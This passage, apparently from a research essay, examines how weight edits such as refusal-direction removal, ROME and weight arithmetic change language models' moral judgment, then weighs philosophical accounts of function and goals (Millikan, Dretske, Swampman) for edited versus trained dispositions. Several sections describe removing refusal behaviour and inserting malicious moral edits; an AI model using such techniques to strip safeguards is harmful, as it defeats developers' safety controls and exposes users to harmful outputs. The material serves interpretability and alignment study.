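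Differences in the surrounding software can look like effects of an edit. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem by comparing the exact text that reached each model, then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the right template. In an earlier pilot, he had compared two versions compressed with different tools, and removing refusals had seemed to eliminate low confidence. With uncompressed models, Gemma's low-confidence answers became more common after the edit.

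### Random edits of equal size

Fafuła did not compare refusal removal with a random edit, so his results don't show whether optimism comes from losing the refusal direction or from any disturbance of the weights. When a model is almost evenly split on a decision, even an arbitrary disturbance might shift it consistently one way, though Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise instead. If such a disturbance were equally likely to make a model more or less optimistic, two model families would both become more optimistic a quarter of the time.

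A fair control has to change the weights by the same amount as the real edit. When an editor removes a direction r of length one from a layer W, the size of the change is the length of Wᵀr. For the tiny layer used earlier, W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], removing r = (1, 0) gives Wᵀr = (2, 1), which has length √5, or about 2.24. Removing (0, 1) instead gives (1, 3), which has length √10, or about 3.16. The second edit is 41% larger although both remove one direction, so an experimenter would have to scale it by 0.71 to match the first. The experimenter would also need several random directions to see how much the results vary by chance.

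In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared refusal removal with random edits in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a moral judgment test of 48 multiple-choice scenarios. Removing refusal lowered the model's score from 75% (36 correct answers) to 60.4% (29). Random edits of equal size left the score at 74.7%, with a spread of 0.7 points, and random edits twice that size left it at 74%.

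Removing a random direction mostly tests whether the edit disturbs the model in general, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction rarely aligns with anything the model uses. Removing a direction with a known meaning is a more demanding control. Reblitz-Richardson also removed a direction that distinguishes text in the assistant's voice from neutral text, and Llama's moral score stayed at 75%. The loss of judgment therefore seems specific to the refusal direction.

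The drop in the moral score also doesn't seem to result from refusing less. At half strength, the edit lowered the score by 8.3 points, but the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, the same as before the edit. At full strength it refused 47.5%. The half-strength result is the opposite of what one would expect from an edit that only blocked the route from judgment to refusal, though the sample is small and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 2 to 17 points.

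### Two readings of OLMo-3

The same kind of edit had a different result in OLMo-3, another open model, with 7 billion parameters. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero, while its moral judgment hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson's main text gives a moral judgment score of 0.75 before the edit and 0.73 after it, but an appendix gives 0.75 before and 0.79 after.

With 48 questions, those scores correspond to 35, 36 and 38 correct answers. One reading is one answer below the starting point, and the other is two above it. The standard error of a single score near 0.75 is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 48), or about 0.06, although asking the same questions before and after makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that. Neither reading is evidence of a gain or a loss. A drop of a few points could still go unnoticed, so "nearly intact" is a better description than "unaffected".

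A third experiment supports the same conclusion less directly. The score on its 120 questions went from 0.742 to 0.750, but Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from the activations at one layer while the model ran and left the weights alone. The model kept refusing harmful requests, and its refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. It refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed none of these decisions. A judge should therefore insist on tests of the edited weights, since a temporary change along the same direction can have a quite different effect.

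Probes for moral content scored 100% on both models before and after the weight edit. OLMo-3 could still tell right from wrong about as well as before, but this no longer led it to refuse, so the edit is best described as changing how the model's judgment affected its actions. In Llama, the edit changed judgment too, even though the probe could still read the moral information. Llama may also have lost some knowledge, since a probe can score perfectly despite a partial loss.

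### Why one model family is not enough

To find out why Llama and OLMo-3 differ, Reblitz-Richardson took matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. The test measured how much of the effect on refusal remained when the copy included only directions that carry moral content. In OLMo-3, 16 such directions reproduced about 24% of the full effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgment. In Llama, the figures were 85% and 79%.

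This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama draws on much of the same moral content as judgment. Removing Llama's refusal direction would then also remove some of that content. The contrast is weaker when the experiment uses the same layer in both models, where OLMo-3's figures are 43% and 53%. The models also differ in training and design, and Reblitz-Richardson claims only a correlation between what refusal depends on and how cleanly an edit removes it.

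A third model, Qwen2.5, stopped refusing altogether, and its moral score fell from 87.5% to 81.2% (42 correct answers to 39), which Reblitz-Richardson reports is within the range of the random edits. So the same method removed all refusal from two models but only about half from the other, which was also the only one to show a clear loss of judgment.

Someone who can test a model directly can describe it without results from other model families. Those results matter when someone wants to apply a finding from one model to another. A reader who had seen only OLMo-3 might assume that refusal removal spares moral judgment, and one who had seen only Fafuła's Qwen might assume that it makes models more confident.

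### When one moral edit affects other scenarios

Huang and colleagues began with a much narrower target, a model's response to a single moral scenario. They assembled 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to hard dilemmas such as those about euthanasia. In one scenario, a student discussing who contributed what to a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate. The researchers edited the model's response to one scenario, then measured its moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the dataset's labels, across many others.

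They compared three methods. ROME, the fact-insertion method described earlier, calculates a change to the weights. FT-M fine-tunes selected weights. In-context editing puts the desired behaviour into the prompt and leaves the weights as they are.

A single edit shifted moral accuracy in other scenarios, and the two methods that alter weights generally shifted it more than the prompt did. Huang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only as bars without printed values, so their results support this ranking better than any exact estimate. In the 2026 conference version, all six charts of the wider effect concern malicious edits, so it is less clear how far the effects of a benevolent edit spread.

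Only ROME is a weight edit in the sense used here, because FT-M trains the model on the new behaviour. Both had wide effects, so a disposition that spreads beyond its target doesn't show that someone inserted it directly. The comparison with the prompt doesn't fully isolate the role of the weights, because aligned models can resist an instruction to behave badly, as Huang and colleagues point out. A weak effect from a prompt may partly reflect that resistance.

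General ability hardly changed. The table gives Llama 3's accuracy before and after edits with ROME, averaged over five edits in each direction.

| Test | Before | After malicious edits | After benevolent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.20% | 61.76% | 61.00% |
| Factual questions | 33.00% | 33.52% | 33.12% |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.60% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| Logical inference between sentences | 85.20% | 84.56% | 84.48% |

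The arithmetic score looks too high for an 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer without showing its working, so that row deserves little weight. Based on the other rows, general damage is unlikely to explain the moral shifts.

A drop in moral accuracy after an edit doesn't show that the model acquired a new moral outlook. Suppose an edit makes a model call one wrong action acceptable, and the word "acceptable" then becomes more likely in every answer. On a test with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, a model that always gave that answer would score 50%, even if its view of particular actions hadn't changed. This is a realistic worry because the edited models that Liu and colleagues tested often repeated the inserted answer even when the prompt negated it. An evaluator can check whether the new wrong answers are all the same, and can ask the questions again with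 the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed. It would also help to compare the results with those from an edit of equal size to an unrelated fact, made with the same method.

Without such checks, moral accuracy can show at most that the model's answers about right and wrong changed widely, not whether the underlying knowledge survived. Huang and colleagues found no substantial difference between edits aimed at what a model would do and edits aimed at how it judges an action.

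Some of the same researchers had seen a similar spread in an earlier study, which they summarise on the project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. After they used ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama 3, the model's measured bias rose for gender and most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation. Again, the methods that alter weights had much stronger effects than the prompt.

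### Choosing tasks and counting changes

Tests of side effects should include tasks close to the target as well as distant ones. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) illustrates why, although its experiments changed activations while the model ran, not the model's weights. The paper reports that some language models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

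Cho and colleagues found a direction for moral value and reversed each activation's component along it:

x′ = x − 2(v̂ᵀx)v̂

The intervention flips the sign of an activation's component along v̂. With v̂ = (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), whereas removing the direction would give (0, 4). In Qwen2.5, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. At the layer where the intervention worked best, the correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated things, such as animal sizes, showed no consistent change.

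The results on the distant tasks make it unlikely that the intervention disturbed the model in general. Testing on nearby tasks revealed side effects, which in this case were improvements. If Cho and colleagues had tested only animal sizes, they would have concluded that only moral judgment had changed.

An edited model that gets ten questions newly wrong and ten others newly right has the same accuracy as before, but it has changed its answer to twenty questions. In a separate study of factual edits, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* avoided this problem by measuring how many answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. It rated the results unsatisfactory for every method except FT-M and in-context editing. Stable benchmark scores, like those for Llama 3 above, can therefore hide many changed answers, so a judge should ask for both the accuracy and the share of answers that stayed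 the same.

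## Judging the edited disposition by selection history

On historical accounts, whether a disposition has a function depends on why it is there, which no behavioural test can settle. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander published the best-known of these accounts between 1973 and 1991, with animals and tools in mind. Each account amounts to a few conditions that someone can check against the record of how a model was made.

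### Conditions for a selected function

Much of the literature after Wright's 1973 article refined its idea, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*. Wright held that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. These conditions don't mention selection, and they are too easy to meet. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, a gas hose leaks, and the scientist who would have repaired it breathes the gas and collapses. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's conditions releasing gas would be its function.

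Neander's 1991 definition rules this out by requiring natural selection. On her account, a part of an organism has the function of doing F if:

- Parts of the same type did F in the organism's ancestors, and doing F helped those ancestors survive and reproduce.
- For that reason, natural selection favoured the genes that produce the part.

Critics of such definitions had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the 17th century without knowing about natural selection. Neander replied that she was analysing what modern biologists mean by "function", not what Harvey meant.

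Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, answers that she isn't analysing anyone's concept. She offers a theory of what functions are, much as chemists have a theory that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and people could recognise gold long before they knew that. Her definition covers learned behaviours, words, customs and artifacts as well as organs. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function", her term for a selected function, if it qualifies in one of these ways:

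- By copying: the item is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly thanks to the properties copied, and it exists because they did F.
- By derivation: something whose own function is to bring about F produced the item, and it normally brings about F by producing items like this one.

Millikan gives the example of a defective can opener that won't open a can however hard anyone forces it, but whose function is still to open cans.

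### Dretske on learned reasons

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked when the information that an internal state carries can explain what an animal does. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state in its brain, C, indicates the light. On Dretske's account, C gives the rat a reason to press the lever if:

- C indicated the light while the rat was learning.
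- C now causes the rat to press the lever.
- Learning connected C to pressing because C indicated the light.

The learning condition matters most. If C had occurred at random, pressing in response to it would rarely have brought food, and the connection between C and pressing would not have formed. Once it has formed, C has the function of indicating the light, so a drug that produces C in the dark makes the rat press by mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise a related idea of Dretske's, that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. On that view, later errors don't change what the state represents.

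Dretske separates the cause that triggers a behaviour from the cause that set up the connection between trigger and behaviour. A drop in temperature triggers a furnace, but an electrician's wiring explains why the drop starts the furnace rather than opening the garage door. For Dretske, reasons help explain why the connection exists. He is also stricter than Millikan about which histories count. An inherited reflex was wired by evolution rather than by the animal's own learning, so in his view the reflex has a function but the animal has no reason for it.

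He treated desires in a similar way. Hunger is a desire for food because, while the rat was hungry, getting food strengthened the movements that led to it. This comes closest to a historical definition of a goal of the conditions considered so far.

### Selected functions in trained networks

Read literally, Neander's definition excludes neural networks, which have no ancestors or genes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these biological details are inessential, and that a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it did that reduced the loss during training. It doesn't matter that gradient steps aren't random, because evolution and training both make it meaningful to call performance normal or abnormal.

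In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what a network's internal states are about. They hold that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. Carrying information is not enough, because smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. Evolution kept neurons in the primary visual cortex because their firing correlated with edges in the visual scene, so a neuron that fires where there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

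A model trained only on text can carry information about the world indirectly. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have heard and read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the required selection history mainly in fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, and engineers train a second network to predict the rankings. The engineers then adjust the model so that the second network scores its answers highly. If the raters prefer true answers, internal states that help the model answer truthfully persist. Those states acquire a function that concerns the world, and a false answer becomes a failure to perform that function.

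In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that learning to predict the next word may sometimes be enough to give a network's internal states the function of tracking things beyond text, even though the task seems to concern only text. For instance, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may retain states because they track the position on the board.

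They deny that a language model gains new representations when someone connects it to a robot body, since no learning has fitted its internal states to the robot's movements. By the same reasoning, the object detector that Claude built from idle units in a simulated agent carried information from the start, but selection had not given it the function of representing anything.

Selection history can also leave a function unclear. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible. Neander held that the toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, while others say they represent food, because food kept toads alive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects such cases to Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem", the problem of explaining how a state can have one definite content when things it does not represent can also cause it. Human feedback creates a similar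 puzzle. When raters are right, they rank an answer highly both because it is true and because they believe it, but when they are wrong, training favours what they believe. Someone could therefore argue that such training creates the function of satisfying raters, and that telling the truth is only the usual way of doing so.

### Why a function is not yet a goal

A theory of what internal states represent is not a theory of goals. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

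They do write that optimisation "creates a clear sense of a goal". In training, that goal is low loss, but it doesn't follow that the trained model pursues low loss or anything else. Breeders select sheepdogs for obedience, but a sheepdog need not have the goal of being obedient.

Wojciech Kryszak raised a related difficulty in a comment on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Engineers also tune the settings of an ordinary feedback controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, until it performs well. If tuning is selection, the controller's settings have selected functions too, but many people would hesitate to say that the controller wants anything.

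Millikan holds that the function of an explicit intention coincides with its content, so the function of an intention to catch a train is to get the person onto a train. On this account, a goal is a state that represents an outcome and has the function of bringing it about. A simple habit of mentioning trains whenever the topic is travel involves no such state. A model might have one if it tracked how close a conversation was to the topic of trains and chose its words to bring it closer. Finding such a state requires testing the model's internals, and the state's history becomes relevant only after it has been found.

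### What the twins' histories imply

The trained twin and the edited twin have identical weights, and both steer conversations about travel towards trains. The editor's purposes could give the habit a function under Wright's conditions or by Millikan's derivation, so we leave them aside. If no selection lies behind the edit, the accounts imply the following:

| Account | Trained twin | Edited twin |
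|---|---|---|
| Wright | The habit is there because it produces talk of trains, so it has that function | The habit produces talk of trains but is not there for that reason, so it has no function |
| Neander, as written | No function, since the model has no ancestors or genes | No function, since the model has no ancestors or genes |
| Millikan, by copying | A function, if each step of training copies the last closely enough | No function |
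| Dretske | Travel as a topic is a learned reason for mentioning trains | Travel as a topic triggers talk of trains but is not a learned reason for it |

The way fine-tuning works supports the claim that training copies a habit. When a model is fine-tuned on examples, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. Training pushes up the model's score for that word with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the next word in a sentence about getting to Vienna is "train", and the model at first gives it a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.9 and the push is 0.98. The first adjustment creates a slight preference for trains, which has no function yet, just as a new mutation has none. Each later version of the model inherits the preference from the one before, and the preference persists because its earlier versions lowered the loss. When p reaches 0.9,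 the loss and the push are both about 0.1, so training barely changes the preference.

Those versions, though, only assigned probabilities to words in finished examples and never steered a conversation. Had the group used reinforcement learning, the model would have written its own replies, and training would have reinforced the ones that brought up trains. "Steering conversations" would then be a better description of the habit's function. A historical account therefore needs a record of the training method, not only that the model was trained.

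The difference between the twins matters when the habit doesn't work. Suppose a user asks how to get from Paris to Lyon and neither twin mentions trains. The trained twin's habit has failed to do what training retained it for, whereas the edited twin's habit hasn't failed, because it doesn't extend to that question. But suppose both twins bring up trains when asked about the travelling salesman problem, a mathematical puzzle about finding the shortest route. If they mistook the topic for travel, both made an error, because their ability to recognise topics came from the training they share.

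### Old functions in edited parts

Which of its earlier functions an edited model keeps depends on whether functions belong to the whole set of weights or to parts of the network. Goldstein and Levinstein write of the function of a weight configuration. If that means all the weights together, changing a single number creates a configuration that training never retained, and the edited model has no selected functions. This is hard to accept, because a person who loses a kidney still has a heart whose function is to pump blood. If functions belong to parts, the unedited parts keep theirs, and an edited part can keep its function even when it can no longer perform it. But it is then hard to say what the parts of a network are, since a single behaviour may depend on components in many layers.

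Refusal removal gives the clearest malfunction. Safety training presumably strengthened certain components because they wrote to the refusal direction when a request was harmful. After the edit, no input can make them do so. Like the broken can opener, they can no longer perform their function, even though the editor wanted this result. A vasectomy likewise succeeds by making a tube unable to do what it evolved to do. Calling the edited components malfunctioning is therefore not a criticism of the edit.

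The malfunction can be local. In the OLMo-3 model that Reblitz-Richardson edited, only the route from judgment to refusal seems to have stopped performing its function. Some side effects are neither functions nor malfunctions. The optimism that Fafuła measured has no selected function, because no process retained it for its effects. It would be part of a malfunction only if training had given some component the function of making balanced forecasts.

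An insertion may leave old functions intact if it rewrites an idle unit, since that unit had no function to lose. But ROME writes into a block that is already in use. If the new response spreads to similar inputs and spoils answers the model used to get right, a part with an old function has failed, even though the inserted response has no function of its own.

### The objection from physical duplicates

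Many people will find the verdict on the twins absurd because they think that two physically identical systems in the same surroundings must either both have a goal or both lack it. Philosophers have used Swampman to raise this objection for decades. However, defenders of historical accounts designed their replies for a case that would take a miracle, and weight edits are routine.

Millikan compares the heart of an accidental double to fool's gold. The heart has the marks by which people recognise a function, but not the history those marks normally indicate. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports a similar reply from Papineau. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and being able to imagine another liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same doesn't count against that discovery. If the historical account is likewise a discovery about representation, intuitions about Swampman don't refute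 it.

These comparisons work less well for edits, because edited models actually exist, and a theory of water does have to cover the liquid in actual taps. Millikan also claims that the right present organisation is, in our world, "an infallible index" of a selected function. That was plausible when nothing as intricate as an animal had ever arisen without selection, but it is less plausible when an editor can write a goal-like disposition into a model directly. Millikan could reply that editors have purposes and that an edit may derive a function from them. She also says that her case doesn't rest wholly on accidental doubles being improbable, because litmus paper might turn red in odd circumstances without any acid, and acidity would still be what it is.

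Even so, actual edits could show that "goal" covers more than one thing. Millikan points out that jade turned out to be two different minerals, and that nobody could assume in advance that functions would form a single kind. If researchers find that they need the word "goal" for edited models as much as for trained ones, anyone who defines goals by selection history may have to accept that goals, like jade, are more than one kind of thing.

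### Whether edited and trained dispositions form one kind

Another of Millikan's replies doesn't depend on how rare the case is. In *On Swampkinds*, she defines a "real kind" as a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that people can learn about some by studying others. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general because frogs inherit copied genes and face similar selection pressures. Swampman probably has a salivation reflex, as humans do, but only because he duplicates one human. No causal process connects him with people in general. A science of human psychology therefore doesn't cover him, and Millikan concludes that its terms, such as "belief" and "desire", don't apply to him.

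For edited models, the practical question is whether findings about trained dispositions also hold for edited ones, and whether there is a reason they should. They hold automatically for the twins, as findings about Davidson's body hold for Swampman's, but they may not hold for real edits. Skianis and Likas found that rewording prompts hurt edited models more than at least one fine-tuned version, which is some evidence that edited and trained dispositions belong to different kinds. However, an edited model is a copy of a trained one in most respects, and its new disposition often relies on trained abilities. It is therefore causally connected to other models in a way that Swampman is not connected to other people.

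Millikan also argues that present dispositions cannot replace history in determining what thoughts refer to. How Swampman would react to rabbits depends on whether he has his glasses, is at a magicians' convention, or has had his brain put in a vat. To decide which reactions count, we have to specify which conditions are normal, and she thinks only history determines that.

Evaluators face the same problem. Suppose an edited model mentions trains in ordinary conversations but stops mentioning them when given ten pages of random characters. This might be a limit of its habit, or the random characters might break the model. The trained twin's training examples help evaluators decide which, because they show the conditions in which training strengthened the habit. The edited twin has no such examples, although its earlier training still shows what sort of text it normally received. A structuralist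 can respond that evaluators don't need this history, because they can choose the conditions in which people will use the model. But that choice reflects the evaluators' interests, and Millikan wants a standard that is independent of them.

### A copied car and a rearranged brain

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Dretske's reply, in which a whirlwind happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves with the level in the tank, but Dretske expects people to agree that showing the level isn't its function, so it doesn't represent the level. He then asks them to say the same about Swampman's brain.

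The car example carries over to edits better than the comparisons with gold and water, because mechanics do alter instruments. Suppose a mechanic rewires a working fuel gauge so that its needle follows the engine's temperature. The gauge now fails to perform its old function of showing the fuel level. Most people would add that the needle is now for showing temperature, but they would be relying on the mechanic's purpose, which is a source of functions separate from selection.

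Another comparison in the same work fits edited models even more closely. If a swamp creature's brain only loosely resembled Millikan's, so that the creature coped badly with the world, people would tend to think its "concepts" weren't definitely about anything, rather than that it had many false beliefs about her cats and her family. If someone rearranged Millikan's own brain into exactly that pattern, people would be much more willing to say that she had those false beliefs, although the two brains would be physically the same.

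An edited model is like the rearranged brain because it already had a history when someone changed it. The brain example also weakens the objection from duplicates, since people intuitively judge two identical systems differently in that case. But it supports only part of the historical verdict, because it helps explain why an edited model can make errors by its old standards but not why a newly inserted disposition should have no function.

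*Teleosemantics and Swampman* also explains why people can still describe Swampman in ordinary terms. By luck, his brain contains an accurate map of Davidson's house, much as a hiker could find a rock shaped like the house and use it to work out the layout. The map isn't supposed to match the house, but it does, so observers can assign it "pragmatic" content and say that Swampman opens the door because he expects to see his mother. An engineer could similarly say that the edited twin "aims" to talk about trains in order to predict its behavior, without claiming that the habit has a selected function.

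### Two laboratories and one set of weights

All these replies treat Swampman as a supposed example of a thinking creature. Philosophers can also use him as a control to test whether scientific explanations need a creature's history, without settling what kind he belongs to. Neuroscientists can test whether a brain region contributes to a task by disabling it and seeing whether performance gets worse. Similarly, a philosopher can imagine removing a creature's history and ask whether explanations of its abilities get worse.

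Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which of them it has. Both laboratories would use the same methods to study how their subject remembers things and finds his way around, build the same models, and predict his behaviour equally well. If so, the laboratories' explanations don't depend on the subject's history, and a concept of representation that serves those explanations shouldn't require it. Swampman can be a useful test case even though he is unrealistic, just as researchers can test a frog's vision with cardboard insects even though cardboard isn't prey.

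The same test can be set up with the twins without relying on an improbable event, so replies that appeal to Swampman's improbability don't apply here. Any explanation of how the trained twin produces its talk of trains is equally true of the edited twin, because two interpretability teams, one studying each twin, would receive identical files.

The argument applies only to explanations of how a system does something, not of how it came to do it. In Dretske's terms, the twins have the same triggering cause but different structuring causes. The teams would agree about what triggers talk of trains, but they couldn't learn from the files why travel leads to trains in the first place. A defender of history still has to show that some explanation people need in practice depends on that answer. Judgments of malfunction are the best candidate. A team can discover from the weights that a component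 writes nothing to the refusal direction, but not whether that counts as a failure. Training history could supply the missing standard, but so could the wishes of developers or users.

Real edited models test historical accounts less decisively than the imaginary twins do. Biologists can find organisms with new traits that selection has not yet favoured, but defenders of historical accounts can usually point to an older mechanism that might give the new trait a function. They can reply the same way about edited models, because many edits rely on structure that training built. A real edited model that seemed to have a goal would therefore not refute historical accounts by itself.

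### Science that doesn't consult history

*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* uses scientific practice to argue against historical accounts of representation. Neuroscientists and psychologists freely attribute representations without explicit reference to evolutionary history, so their concept seems to concern a system's present state. Language model researchers often do the same. Someone who trains a probe to read moral information from a model's activations doesn't first check how the model acquired that information.

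Harvey identified the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, but that doesn't show that selection was irrelevant to what he found. His evidence was reliable because hearts that pump were selected for pumping. Edited models can differ in their history even when everything researchers measure is the same, so researchers can't infer the history from those measurements.

*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* proposes that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, rather than what it was selected for in the past. Selection pressure here means a force that pushes a system towards one state and away from others, whether or not that force produced the system's current state. For a neural network, the loss supplies the force.

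A toy example shows how this would apply to the twins. Let s be the strength of the habit of mentioning trains, and let the fine-tuning loss be (s − 1)², which is lowest at s = 1. Both twins have s = 1. If something raises s to 1.2, the gradient is 0.4, and a training step with learning rate η = 0.1 lowers s to 1.16. Training corrects both twins in the same way, so either both habits have a function or neither does. This avoids the verdict that only one of them does, which many people find absurd.

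It is hard to say which loss counts. Suppose the developers switch to a loss of s², which penalises the habit. At s = 1 the gradient is now 2, and one step lowers s to 0.8, so the pressure works against the habit in both twins. Once training stops, no loss acts on the weights. A supporter of this view could choose the last loss the developers used, but that brings history back in and judges the edited twin by a loss from a training run it never went through. If the supporter instead chooses the loss the developers would use next, the function depends on their plans, and the same weights could gain or lose a function without anyone changing them.

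## Finding the selection history an edited disposition does have

The edited twin's habit had no selected function because the example ruled out any selection behind it. Few real edits lack a selection history entirely. An edit may rely on parts that training shaped, an optimiser may have found some of the new weight values, someone may have picked the edit from several versions, and people may later copy the model because of its new behaviour. Any of these gives the disposition a selection history, but it has a selected function only if the process kept something because that thing produced this disposition. Often the process kept it for another reason.

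### Dispositions that an edit releases

Developers train chat models to answer requests helpfully and to refuse harmful ones. When an editor removes the refusals, the model answers harmful requests out of a habit that training selected, rather than one the edit taught it.

Whether this history covers answers to harmful requests depends on how broadly one describes the habit. Most of the requests that strengthened it were probably harmless, such as questions about recipes or homework. But a function can extend beyond the cases that produced it. A diver's heart has the function of pumping blood underwater, even if none of the diver's ancestors ever dived. By the same reasoning, an edited model that explains how to pick a lock is doing what its habit of answering was selected to do. The comparison is imperfect because safety training, the most recent selection, worked against answering harmful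 requests, although the general habit still has its selected function.

This assumes that the model would have answered such requests without safety training. Someone who has an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, can test that. If the checkpoint explains lock-picking and the finished model refuses, the edit probably restored an old disposition. If the checkpoint doesn't answer either, the edit may have produced something new. The same test could help explain the optimism that Fafuła found after refusal removal. An optimistic checkpoint would suggest that safety training had suppressed the optimism. Even then, the optimism might have been a by-product of earlier training rather than something it selected for.

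Amplifying a component, as *Steer2Edit* does, is a different case. A component that training shaped to make answers truthful keeps that function when an editor doubles its output, but training did not select for the doubled strength. If training had settled near the lowest loss, a much greater strength would have raised the loss, so selection favoured the original strength over the new one.

### Old parts with new effects

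Edits that add a behaviour often put existing parts to a new use, which biologists call exaptation. Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed the term in *Exaptation* because other biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their present role and for any feature that is useful now. One of their examples, from Darwin, is the unfused skull of young mammals, which helps them pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, also have unfused skulls, so Gould and Vrba call the feature an exaptation for birth. They use "function" only for what an adaptation does, and call the use of an exaptation an "effect".

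An exaptation may have been selected for another role or never selected at all. Li and colleagues describe a simulated agent that could already go to objects and gained the ability to pick them up. This agent has parts of both kinds.

| Part of the agent | What training kept it for | Use after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Reaching a named object | Reaching a named object |
| Response to "go to" | Starting the navigation | Starting it for "pick up" as well |
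| Idle units | Nothing known | Detecting the object in front of the agent |

If the agent gets lost on the way to the object, a part with a selected function has failed. If it reaches the object but doesn't pick it up because the detector doesn't activate, the failed part has no selected function. Gould and Vrba's term "exaptation" applies only loosely here, because they use it for traits that help an organism survive and reproduce, and the agent's new ability is useful only to people.

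A behaviour can have a function that one of its parts lacks. The African black heron fishes by stretching its wings forward over shallow water, which shades the water and makes the fish easier to see. Gould and Vrba call the wings an adaptation for flight and an exaptation for shading, but they call the posture, which appears to have a genetic basis, an adaptation for fishing. The edited agent has no equivalent of the posture, because an editor's program wrote the connections between its old abilities.

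Later training could give an edited disposition a selection history. Gould and Vrba discuss a hypothesis that early vertebrates first laid down calcium phosphate in their skin to store phosphate, and that bone came to support the body only much later. On this hypothesis, the later changes that added more mineral and arranged the bones into a skeleton are adaptations for support. Similarly, if developers later rewarded the agent for picking things up, the adjustments from that training could have the function of picking things up, even though the ability began with an edit.

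### Selection inside the calculation

ROME, a method for inserting facts into a model, uses gradient descent to find a value vector and then writes the result into the model's weights. Each version of the vector resembles the one before, and the final version is kept because it makes the model say, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. If training counts as a selection process, then this search does too.

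A ROME edit therefore has a short and narrow selection history. The search favoured a vector that made the model say "Paris" after certain prompts without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be, but it did not favour a general belief about the tower's location. If the edited model still says "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is not, the inserted vector hasn't failed at anything the search selected it for. The model's trained ability to handle negation may have failed, which would be a malfunction of a part that predates the edit. The key that triggers the response has no selection history of this kind, because the editor computes it by averaging activations.

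A refusal direction can also be computed by subtracting one average from another. This calculation doesn't choose among candidates by their effects, so it adds no selection of its own. Some editors, however, have a program try many versions of an edit and keep the one that scores best, which does select among actual candidates.

In weight arithmetic, an editor trains two copies of a model towards opposite traits and adds the difference between their weights to a third model. The edit's selection history comes from the training of those two copies. Suppose a weight rises by 0.2 in the copy trained to flatter and falls by 0.1 in the copy trained to be blunt, so the editor adds 0.3. Of that amount, 0.2 reproduces a change that training kept because it helped the first copy match flattering text. The other 0.1 reverses a change kept for helping the second copy match blunt text. No process selected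 that reversal for producing flattery, and the editor inferred that it would have this effect. Part of an edit can therefore lack a history of selection for the intended trait, even when the edit is made entirely from trained weights.

### A gene from another species

A gene therapy experiment is a close biological parallel to transplanted weights. Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind because their eyes have only two of the three pigments needed for full colour vision. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, used a virus to carry the human gene for the missing pigment into the retinas of adults. In more than a year of tests before treatment, two monkeys could not tell certain shades of blue-green and red-violet from grey. About 20 weeks after the injections, both could, and the improvement lasted more than two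 years.

The new ability appeared at about the time the gene became strongly active, so Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' brains had not rewired themselves. They suggest that the new signal may have used the existing circuits for blue and yellow. A small addition produced a new disposition because the rest of the visual system could already use it, much as the network edited to understand "jump" could already combine other verbs with other words.

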